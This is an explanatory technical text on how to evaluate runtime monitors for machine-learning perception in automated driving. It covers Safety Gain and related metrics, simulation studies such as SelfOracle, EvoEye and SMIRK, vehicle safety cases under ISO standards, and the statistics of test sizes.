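Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the total hazard of the system without a monitor. This total must be the same for all monitors tested on the same data, so readers can check published tables by comparing the sums.

A single photograph doesn't show what happens next, so testers who work with images need a substitute for the two returns. The simplest one treats all errors as equally bad. It sets *S* to 0 if the system accepts a wrong label and 1 otherwise, and *M* to 0 if the system rejects a correct label and 1 otherwise. Safety Gain is then TP/*n*, Residual Hazard is FN/*n* and Availability Cost is FP/*n*. Dividing Safety Gain by the share of wrong predictions gives recall, and dividing Residual Hazard by the same share gives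 the missed-detection rate. Dividing Availability Cost by the share of correct predictions gives the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example of 100,000 images, with 900 errors caught, 100 missed and 4,950 false alarms, Safety Gain is 0.009, Residual Hazard is 0.001 and Availability Cost is 0.0495.

The measures become more useful when errors have different weights. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 images. In 90 of them, it confuses two similar speed limits, and the tester gives each of these errors a weight of 0.1. In the other 10, it reads a stop sign as a speed limit, and each error has a weight of 1. The total hazard is (9 + 10)/10,000 = 0.0019.

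| | Speed-limit errors caught (of 90) | Stop-sign errors caught (of 10) | Recall | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 80 | 1 | 81% | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |
| Monitor B | 40 | 9 | 49% | 0.0013 | 0.0006 |

Monitor A has the higher recall, but monitor B removes more of the hazard under the weights used. B is better as long as confusing two speed limits is less than a fifth as bad as misreading a stop sign. Testers can publish this break-even ratio with the result.

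Raw Safety Gain and Availability Cost values are easy to misread because they depend on how often the model is wrong. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a small CIFAR-10 classifier, using images with altered brightness. It had a Safety Gain of 0.074 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. Dividing these values by the shares of wrong and correct predictions, respectively, shows that the monitor rejected 23% of the errors and 23% of the correct labels, so it did no better than a random monitor. In the runway experiments by Dario and colleagues, combining three monitors raised Safety Gain to 0.097, more than twice that of any single monitor. The combination caught 48% of the detector's errors but rejected 39% of the images that the detector had handled correctly.

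### Counting only hazardous errors on recorded images

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the three measures to an object detector and road photographs from BDD100K. Their monitor is a set of learned rules about weather, type of road, time of day and image quality. They scored it and several alternatives on about 2,300 images, first counting any object the detector missed as an error, then counting only missed cars in the region directly ahead.

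| Monitor | Any missed object: Safety Gain | Availability Cost | Missed car ahead: Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Learned rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The learned rules raised an alarm on 3.2% of the images. More than half of those alarms were correct by the first count, but none were correct by the second, because none were raised on images with a hazardous miss. Salvi and colleagues judge their monitor favourably because of its low Availability Cost, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have done better by the second count, with the same Safety Gain and zero Availability Cost.

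The second result is based on very few images. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but here the total varies from 0.0038 to 0.0057, or about 9 to 13 images. The neural network raised alarms on 8% of the images in the first test and 77% in the second, so the two tests can't have used the same monitor with the same threshold.

A detector can miss even a car straight ahead without causing a collision. In the system that Salvi and colleagues describe, a tracker keeps track of objects from earlier frames and loses a car only after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then lead to a crash. Single photographs can't show whether a detector misses the same car 14 times in a row.

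### The pedestrian-braking simulation

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor's effect on accidents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used an object detector rather than a classifier, so the method applies to traffic-sign monitors but the numbers do not. In the test, a car is driving along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if the detector draws a box around a pedestrian that overlaps a danger zone in front of the car.

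The monitor raises an alarm if the image contrast falls below a limit, which can indicate fog or a faulty camera. It also raises one if the boxes in successive frames are inconsistent, for example if a box suddenly appears in front of the car. Any alarm stops the car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times for 220 time steps each, with 12 kinds of image disturbance, such as smoke, sun flare and missing blocks of pixels, most of them at several strengths.

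They then scored the monitor in two ways. The first compared its alarms with the detector's errors, frame by frame. The second compared what happened to the car and the pedestrian with and without the monitor.

| Scored on | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In the first evaluation, the monitor caught 76% of the errors and rejected 9% of the correct frames. In the second, it prevented only half the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. These figures are consistent with the monitor preventing accidents in four of eight runs.

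Most of the gap in availability comes from the different effects an alarm has in the two evaluations. A false alarm loses one frame in the frame-by-frame evaluation, but in the simulation the first alarm stops the car and ends the run, so all the remaining frames are lost. If false alarms came independently on 9% of frames, the first would come after about 11 frames on average, out of 220. Correct alarms also reduce driving time. If the detector misses a pedestrian far away on the pavement, an alarm is correct by the frame-by-frame evaluation, but in the simulation it stops a car that was in no danger.

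The gap in safety arises because a monitor can catch three quarters of the errors and still miss the ones that lead to accidents. A disturbance that leaves the contrast high and the bounding boxes consistent can hide the pedestrian for the whole run without causing an alarm. Such a run counts as one accident, though it may add only a few dozen missed errors to the frame count.

The second result is poor compared with stopping the car at random. A device that ignored the camera and stopped the car at the first step in a randomly chosen 80% of runs would lose no more driving time than the monitor did, and would prevent about 80% of the accidents. The monitor prevented four of the eight. With so few accidents, that could be bad luck, but it is no evidence that the monitor's alarms came at the right moments.

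The simulation's assumptions also affect the result in different directions. The car stops instantly, from one frame to the next, so an alarm just before impact prevents the accident. A real car at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop, so some of the four prevented accidents might have happened anyway. But a real car could drive on after a needless stop, so the loss of 80% is probably too high. The safety score counts only collisions with the pedestrian, so a car hit from behind after a false alarm would not have counted.

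### Running each scenario with and without the monitor

The 2025 survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes the basic design for such tests, which is to play the same scenarios with and without the monitor. For a traffic-sign monitor, a scenario could be a car approaching a junction with a worn stop sign, with the accident defined as a collision with crossing traffic. The procedure has five steps:

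1. Fix the scenarios in advance, including the route, traffic, weather, faults and the seed of the random number generator.
2. Run each scenario without the monitor's response. Let the monitor log its alarms, but don't let them affect the car.
3. Run some scenarios twice in this way to check that the simulator repeats them exactly. If it doesn't, run every scenario several times, or chance differences will look like effects of the monitor.
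4. Run each scenario again with the response switched on, using realistic braking and traffic behind the car.
5. Compare the two runs of each scenario.

The comparison has four possible outcomes. The numbers below are for an invented test with 1,000 scenarios.

| | No crash with the monitor | Crash with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **No crash without it** | 935 | 5 |
| **Crash without it** | 42 | 18 |

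The monitor prevented 42 crashes and caused 5. If every crash counts as 1 and a perfect classifier would have avoided them all, Safety Gain is (42 − 5)/1,000 = 0.037 and Residual Hazard is (18 + 5)/1,000 = 0.023. Testers should also publish the four counts, because Safety Gain, which can be negative, doesn't show how many crashes the monitor caused. Guerin and colleagues found an example of a monitor introducing hazard in a system that chooses an emergency landing site for a drone. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when scored on whether it rejected unsafe sites, but about a third when scored on where the drone would have landed, because rejecting a safe site sometimes left only a worse one.

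To measure availability, testers need to record more than collisions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) records the number of collisions, whether the car completes its route, and how long it takes. Route completion matters because preventing a collision may leave the car stuck. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks a driving model's planned path and looks for another manoeuvre if the path is unsafe. The system raised the share of successful routes for all three driving models tested, mainly by avoiding collisions, but in some cases it avoided a collision and then left the car stopped because it found no acceptable way to continue.

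### Measuring warning time

An alarm has to come early enough for the response to work. If a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the warning has to come at least

*t* + *v*/(2*a*)

before the collision would occur. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², this is 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.6 seconds at 108 km/h. If the system hands over to a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react, the car needs 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h.

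Testers can measure warning time in the runs where alarms trigger no response, so the crash still happens. They count a crash as predicted only if an alarm came early enough to leave time for the response. They also have to count false alarms on uneventful stretches at the same threshold, since a monitor that raises alarms all the time would have the longest warning times.

Two studies used this approach to compare monitors. Neither let the alarms control the car, so they measured prediction, not prevention.

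### SelfOracle

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) tested a monitor called SelfOracle on neural networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. Like the reconstruction monitor described earlier, SelfOracle uses a network trained to redraw normal images. This network is an autoencoder, which compresses each image before redrawing it. SelfOracle averages the redrawing error over recent frames and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving and chose the value that those errors should exceed 5% or 1% of the time.

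The researchers ran 72 simulations of two laps each, with three steering networks, three tracks and eight conditions. One condition was the same as in training. The others added rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, or that cycle combined with one kind of weather. A crash or a departure from the road counted as a failure. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds. They reserved the 50 frames before each failure, more than four seconds, as time to react, and SelfOracle had to raise an alarm in the window before that period. They ignored the 60 frames after each failure, while the car recovered.

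With the 5% threshold, the best version of SelfOracle predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%) in the altered conditions. It also raised false alarms in 1,027 of 8,649 normal windows (11.9%), so only 28% of its alarms came before a failure. An earlier method, DeepRoad, predicted 33% of the failures, with false alarms in 9.7% of the normal windows. In the conditions SelfOracle was trained on, it raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows, or roughly one a minute. The results don't support the pairing of 77% with a 1% false-alarm rate in the paper's introduction. With the 1% threshold, the false-alarm rate in the training conditions fell to 0.2%, and the share of failures predicted fell to 56%.

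The researchers also report that SelfOracle could predict failures up to six seconds ahead, but they advise caution about this result. They designed the weather on their tracks to worsen gradually, so the images looked unusual long before the car failed. A sudden hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, would give no such early sign.

SelfOracle reads only the input, a weakness it shares with some other monitors. Its only connection with the steering network is that both learned from the same images, which *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls the main criticism of the method.

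### EvoEye

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a monitor that estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. It uses the driving system's own signals from the last ten frames: the objects the system has detected, the paths it predicts for them, the path it plans for the car, and its control commands. They tested the monitor on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator.

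The researchers used two scenarios: a motorway where other vehicles cut in and brake, and a junction where the car has to cross traffic. They compared their monitor with SelfOracle and with two rules based on distance and speed. For the results in the table, they set every threshold to target false alarms on 5% of frames.

| | Motorway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs, and how many ended in a collision | 100, 25 | 177, 92 |
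| Recall on frames, new monitor | 47% | 76% |
| Recall on frames, SelfOracle | 31% | 53% |
| Precision on frames, new monitor | 20% | 56% |
| Collisions predicted, ten consecutive alarms required, new monitor | 35% | 72% |
| Collisions predicted, ten consecutive alarms required, SelfOracle | 12% | 44% |
| Mean warning time, three consecutive alarms required, new monitor | 2.31 s | 2.48 s |
| Mean warning time, three consecutive alarms required, SelfOracle | 1.10 s | 1.67 s |

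The ranking of the monitors depends on how many consecutive alarms are required. If a single alarm is enough, SelfOracle predicts 97% of the motorway collisions and the new monitor 81%. That test is almost meaningless, though, because the three seconds before a collision contain about 59 frames, and a monitor that raised alarms at random on 5% of frames would have a 95% chance of raising at least one. Requiring ten alarms in a row, which takes about half a second, removes this effect and puts the new monitor well ahead.

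By the formula above, a mean warning of 2.31 seconds is enough to stop for a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h but not at 108 km/h. A car that cuts in is moving, so avoiding it may take less braking. The means also exclude the collisions the monitor missed, and half the warnings could be much shorter than the mean. Cheng and colleagues based the three-second limit on research into tightening seat belts before a crash, and say it doesn't guarantee enough time to intervene.

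The limit also affects precision. In one motorway run, the improved monitor raised an alarm about four seconds before the collision. The frames from the first of those seconds count as false alarms, even though most drivers would have wanted the warning.

The improved monitor was retrained on simulations chosen because its earlier predictions had been poor. Its recall on frames rose from 47% to 54% on the motorway and from 76% to 78% at the junction. Choosing simulations this way is a good method for finding a monitor's weaknesses, provided the final test uses separate scenarios, as it did here.

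### When the driving system improves

A better driving system can make its monitor less effective. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli demonstrated this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They used a neural network that drove a car in the CARLA simulator, and saved the network at five stages of training. The monitor was a conventional rule that used lidar to measure the distance and relative speed of obstacles, and braked if the car was too close to one.

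The researchers tested each stage in the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. They first ran each scenario without the monitor and recorded the network's commands. Then they replayed the commands with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If the monitor had been able to brake earlier, a false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the test would not have shown whether the monitor could handle that hazard.

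| Traffic and training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, stage 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal, stage 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles, stage 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles, stage 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network became much safer on its own, but the car with the monitor became less safe. With twice as many vehicles, it crashed 18% more often at stage 5 than at stage 2. Averaged over the four levels of traffic, the rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per kilometre. A prediction that assumed the monitor would prevent the same share of crashes at stage 5 as at stage 2 would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low.

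Suppose, for example, that without a monitor a network would cause 80 crashes of a kind the monitor always prevents and 20 of a kind it never prevents. The monitor prevents 80% of the crashes, leaving 20. More training reduces the first kind to 30 but raises the second to 30. Without the monitor, the network would now cause 60 crashes instead of 100, but the monitor prevents only half of them, leaving 30.

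Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that this is common. They trained only one network, it still drove terribly at stage 5, and the car with the monitor was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. Their replay method also can't show accidents that the monitor causes, because the monitor brakes only in the last two seconds. It raised false alarms on 0.4% to 1% of time steps, at ten steps per second, and some of these might have led to rear-end collisions if the car had braked for them. To measure both the accidents a monitor prevents and those it causes, a tester needs the replay and the free second run described earlier.

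For the same reason, a manufacturer that retrains its sign classifier can't multiply the monitor's old missed-detection rate by the new error rate.

### Simulated crashes and recorded roads

All the accidents in these studies happened in simulators. Recordings can't show the effect of braking, and public recordings contain few crashes. Stocco and colleagues turned to simulation partly because the real driving data that others had used contained no crashes. A simulator can produce hundreds of crashes without hurting anyone, and can repeat each one with a different monitor.

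But simulated images differ from real ones, and a monitor that examines images may react to the difference. As noted earlier, artificial night is a poor guide to real night. Some simulation studies avoid this problem by giving the driving system the true positions of all objects, but this also removes the perception errors that a monitor is supposed to catch. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues kept Apollo's full processing of simulated sensor data, though they still call for tests on data from real driving. Simulated drivers and pedestrians may also react differently from real ones, which would affect how often braking leads to a rear-end collision.

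Scenes reconstructed from real drives are a compromise. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) used such scenes to study a driving model that states its plan in words and then outputs a path, and to find out whether a monitor could use disagreement between the two as a warning sign. Of 100 cases in which the stated plan was sound, the path contradicted it in 26, and 7 of those paths were unsafe. Of the other 74 paths, 2 were unsafe. A perfect detector of contradictions would therefore catch 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but 19 of its 26 alarms would be for safe ones. Testers can make this comparison for any monitor before they build a full simulation, to see how closely what it detects is linked to danger. However, reconstructed scenes are probably least reliable when the car leaves the path of the original drive, as it often does in an emergency manoeuvre.

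Recordings from the vehicle's own camera give a better estimate than simulation of how often the monitor raises false alarms and which classifier errors it catches, while simulation shows what those alarms and errors lead to. Testers can compare the monitor's alarm rates on ordinary driving in both. If it raises alarms on 1% of recorded frames and 6% of simulated ones, the Availability Cost measured in the simulator will be far too high for the road. The Safety Gain may also be too high, because the monitor will have prevented some of the simulated crashes by reacting to the simulator's graphics rather than to the hazard. Testers can find these cases by rerunning the prevented crashes without the hazard and checking whether the monitor still raises an alarm.

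## Using benchmark results in a vehicle safety case

Before a manufacturer releases a car with a monitored classifier, it has to convince an assessor that the whole system is safe enough. To do this, it presents a safety case, which *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) defines as a structured argument backed by evidence. The argument breaks a claim about the vehicle into smaller claims until a test or an analysis can support each one.

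For a car that reads speed limit signs, the main claim might be that the car accepts a wrong limit in at most one sign image in 10,000. Monitor results support some of the smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The classifier misreads at most 1% of sign images | Classifier errors on the test images |
| The monitor misses at most 1% of those errors | Missed detections at the threshold used in the car |
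| Discarding a label does not create a new danger | Simulated drives with and without the monitor |
| The test images represent the roads where the car will drive | Data profile, hazard analysis, real recordings |
| The claims above stay true after release | Field data and repeated tests |

Multiplying the two 1% limits gives one in 10,000. But if the data profile leaves out night driving, even a perfect monitor score does not support any claim about driving at night.

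### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, one of the three ISO documents that matter most here, covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions. It has required a hazard analysis and risk assessment since its first edition (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3*, 2011). For a monitor, the relevant malfunctions include program crashes and memory faults that change the alarm threshold. Borg and colleagues noted in 2021 that practices such as code reviews and code coverage tests do not address a machine-learning model's behaviour, because no developer wrote that behaviour as code.

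A monitor can also fail to flag a sign that the classifier has misread, even when the monitor works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses this problem as part of its coverage of hazards from insufficient specifications or performance. Engineers who follow it test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They use most of the benchmark results in a safety case to show that they have met this standard.

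The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. In its summary of the draft, ISO also listed data quality, architectural measures that control failures, and the evidence for the safety argument. A monitor is one such measure.

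All three documents are due to change. The third edition of ISO 26262 will replace the 2018 text. ISO lists Part 8 as a draft standard dated 14 October 2026, while Part 1, the vocabulary, was a working draft in March. The second edition of ISO 21448 was a working draft in July, according to ISO, and ISO/PAS 8800 has been marked "to be revised" since February. A safety case should therefore name the editions it follows.

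Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that standards such as ISO 21448 set high-level requirements and leave each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. A manufacturer therefore can't look up an acceptable miss rate. Borg and colleagues published a complete example of such an argument.

### SMIRK, an open pedestrian-braking prototype

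SMIRK is open-source software that brakes for pedestrians in the simulator Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues built its safety case with AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 pieces of documentation. They kept the operational design domain very small so they could complete the case. In it, the car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

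When the radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, an object detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, the monitor checks the part of the image inside the detector's box and cancels the braking if it raises an alarm. A false alarm therefore leaves the driver to avoid a real pedestrian, while a detector error that the monitor misses can make the car brake for a traffic cone.

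The hazard analysis rated a missed pedestrian as more severe than needless braking but easier to control. The driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can do nothing about needless emergency braking. This supports letting the monitor cancel braking, as long as the driver is watching the road.

The data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, represent both sexes and different ages, and have bounding boxes no more than 10% larger than necessary. Scripts generated 616 runs for each of eight pedestrian figures and 20 for each of five basic shapes, such as cones. Borg and colleagues assigned each figure to only one dataset. They trained the detector and monitor on three adults in casual or business clothes, and used a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and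 a pyramid for the final test.

The monitor is an autoencoder that raises an alarm when its reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. At this threshold, it rejected about as many validation images as there were outliers, so the threshold depends on how many outliers the developers happened to include. The monitor is off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it couldn't reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians. Once it rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object in later images.

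### What the SMIRK tests found

Engineers who had not developed the model ran the final image test. The first three rows below give shares of images, and the last gives the share of five-image sequences.

| Measure | Limit applied | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
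| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the monitor. Within 80 metres, the monitor reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. For every false detection it removed, it discarded nine correct ones, all within 50 metres of the car.

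The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The monitor rejected 3.8% of the detector's correct detections of him, compared with 0.02% for the businesswoman. This is probably because his work clothes differed from the casual and business dress in the monitor's training data. Road workers spend their days next to traffic, so missing them is a serious safety problem, and the overall figures don't show it.

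SMIRK keeps rejecting an object after one alarm, so the share of encounters affected matters more than the share of images. The 2,546 images could come from a few dozen of the worker's 616 runs or from nearly all of them.

Another problem is that the last row of the table applies a limit of 3%, while the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences. The system with the monitor has two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets the limit in the table but not the written requirement.

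Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. It braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. In 13 further scenarios, the system never braked for a basic shape. It also passed when they repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10%.

Four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios used the construction worker. If the monitor wrongly cancelled braking in 4% of encounters with him, all four tests would still succeed about 85% of the time. The system test therefore can't rule out the weakness that the image test revealed.

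The monitor appears twice in the finished argument. It is how SMIRK meets the requirement to reject unfamiliar input, and it helps support the claim that the detector's errors won't cause hazards in use. That claim also relies on the driver, who has to take over when the monitor cancels braking.

### What the SMIRK case does not establish

Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not systematically analysed which parts of its safety case would carry over to such a vehicle, but they expect the requirements to transfer better than the data and deployment work.

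The researchers are most cautious about the objects that are not pedestrians. The simulated scenes contained only scripted objects, so the detector and monitor were not tested on the variety found at a real roadside. All the pedestrians also had the same radar signature, and all the shapes had a simple spherical one. More realistic signatures might have changed the system results.

The safety case by Borg and colleagues covers one driver-assistance system working alone, although a modern car has many. It excludes deliberate attacks because ISO 21448 does. Borg and colleagues list partly hidden pedestrians and objects at close range as known weaknesses within the tested conditions.

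### Turning a requirement into a test size

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its monitor misses fewer than 1% of classifier errors. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability that the monitor catches all of *n* independent errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, a monitor with a miss rate of exactly 1% must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

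The test therefore needs 299 classifier errors, and the monitor has to catch every one. A classifier that misreads 1% of images would make that many errors in about 29,900 independent images.

| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed with no misses | Errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

If the requirement applies to each threat separately, these numbers do too. A test with 299 errors, only ten of them in fog, gives very little evidence of how well the monitor works in fog.

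A test that allows no misses often fails good monitors. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 errors in such a test. A larger test with 773 errors and up to three misses gives the same assurance, and the same monitor would pass it 46% of the time. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because adding images after a failure until the result passes would invalidate the 95% confidence.

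The classifier's own 1% limit needs a similar test. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that both hold is only 90%. Raising the confidence for each limit to 97.5% restores the joint guarantee to 95%, but increases the number of errors needed from 299 to 368.

A 1% miss rate is also ambitious. In experiments by Guérin and colleagues, the Outside-the-Box monitor missed about 23% of errors even after they improved its training data. With that miss rate, the car could meet the limit of one wrong label in 10,000 only if the classifier misread at most about 0.04% of images.

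### Why neighbouring frames count as one result

A camera running at 30 frames per second can record 299 misread images in ten seconds. If those images show just four signs, and the monitor catches either every frame of a sign or none, the test has only four independent results. Catching all four signs would rule out only miss rates above 53%. The 299 errors should therefore come from 299 different signs, spread over many drives.

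SMIRK's final test has 208,884 images, but they come from only 1,888 scripted runs. Within 80 metres, the detector mistook a basic shape for a pedestrian in about 300 images, and the monitor rejected all of them. Borg and colleagues identify these shapes as pyramids, which appeared in only 20 runs. If each run counts as one trial, 20 successes would rule out only miss rates above 14% for the monitor.

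The 14% is still optimistic, because the formula assumes that the runs are a random sample of what the car will meet. The 20 runs instead cover a planned grid of distances and directions, and they all show the same pyramid. As evidence about unfamiliar objects in general, they are closer to one result than to 20.

### Updating the evidence after release

Conditions change after release, and the car will meet objects that nobody included in the data profile, so the manufacturer needs recordings from the road. It can't keep everything, though. The test vehicle in *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) produces about 33 gigabytes of sensor data per kilometre, or 1.7 terabytes per hour at 50 km/h.

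Aslam and colleagues use alarms from two monitors to trigger recording. One monitor compares a camera-based model with a lidar-based one, and the other checks for scenes unlike the training data. Engineers use the recordings to retrain the models. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes the same cycle of building monitors, observing them in operation and feeding the results back into development.

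The 2026 evaluation was qualitative and used a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first scene, the camera model classified a poster of a car as a truck, while the lidar model assigned it no class. One monitor detected the disagreement and stopped the car. In the second scene, the other monitor stopped the car by raising an alarm for a person lying on the ground. After this monitor was retrained on the recording, it no longer raised an alarm in the same kind of scene.

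The repeat run shows that the system had learned this type of scene, but not that it had become safer in general. Retraining also carries a risk, because once lying pedestrians count as familiar, the monitor may not raise a warning even when the perception model fails to recognise one. Testers should therefore check both the model and the monitor on new pictures of people lying in other places and positions. Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately and did not validate the planned switch to a simpler backup system. They plan quantitative tests on public roads.

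Recording images only after alarms also leaves out the errors that the monitor misses. These recordings can show how many alarms were justified, but not what share of errors the monitor caught. To estimate that share, the manufacturer should also label a random sample of images that raised no alarm. If the classifier is wrong on 0.1% of such images, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten missed errors.

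Drivers can also help find errors. For later versions of SMIRK, Borg and colleagues proposed in 2021 to find missed pedestrians by comparing the system's output with the driver's braking. Detecting needless braking by the system would require feedback from the driver, for example through a button. Such reports can't replace the random sample, because a driver who is not paying attention won't report errors.

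The manufacturer should compare the field data with the assumptions in the safety case. If the safety case is based on fog in 2% of driving and the cars encounter it in 6%, testers can reweight the existing results. If the cars encounter a threat that is missing from the data profile, testers need new test images. If the monitor misses a serious error, the manufacturer may have to restrict the system before the new results are ready.

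After retraining the classifier, engineers should refit the monitor, choose its threshold again, and repeat all the tests on images from drives they did not use for training. If they change only the threshold, they can recalculate the image results from saved scores, but they still need to repeat the vehicle tests.

One of the planned SMIRK versions would retrain itself in each car every night. Every car would then have its own classifier, so the original benchmark results would not describe any of them. The manufacturer would have to either find a way to test each update before the car used it, or collect the data centrally and release tested updates less often.

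### Questions for an assessor

The reporting form from the comparison of monitors covers many factual questions, but the assessor also has to decide whether the results support the claims in the safety case. Any of the answers on the right should block acceptance until the manufacturer corrects the problem or narrows the claim.

| Question | Answer that should block acceptance |
|---|---|
| Did the tests use the classifier, monitor, threshold and response that will be in the car? | One of them changed afterwards, and nobody repeated the affected tests |
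| Which mistake is more dangerous after an alarm? | The manufacturer reports only missed errors, although a false alarm can cancel braking |
| Where do the pass limits come from? | Engineers chose them after seeing the results, or the tests apply a looser limit than the written requirement |
| How many independent errors support the miss rate? | The manufacturer knows only the number of frames |
| Which group or condition has the worst result? | There is only an average, or the worst group fails its limit |
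| Do the images cover the operational design domain? | The car may drive at night, but the only night images are artificially darkened ones |
| What happens to the vehicle after an alarm? | Nobody tested the response, or it relies on a driver who may not have time to react |
| Does the monitor reduce harm? | The car has as many serious accidents with it as without it |
| How will the manufacturer find missed errors after release? | It records data only when the monitor raises an alarm |
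| What happens after retraining? | The new classifier can reach customers before the tests are complete |

Narrowing the claim can solve some of these problems. If the night results are missing, the manufacturer can exclude night driving from the operational design domain, as long as the car reliably detects darkness and switches the function off. The manufacturer can't solve SMIRK's problem with the construction worker this way, because a car can't keep road workers off the road.
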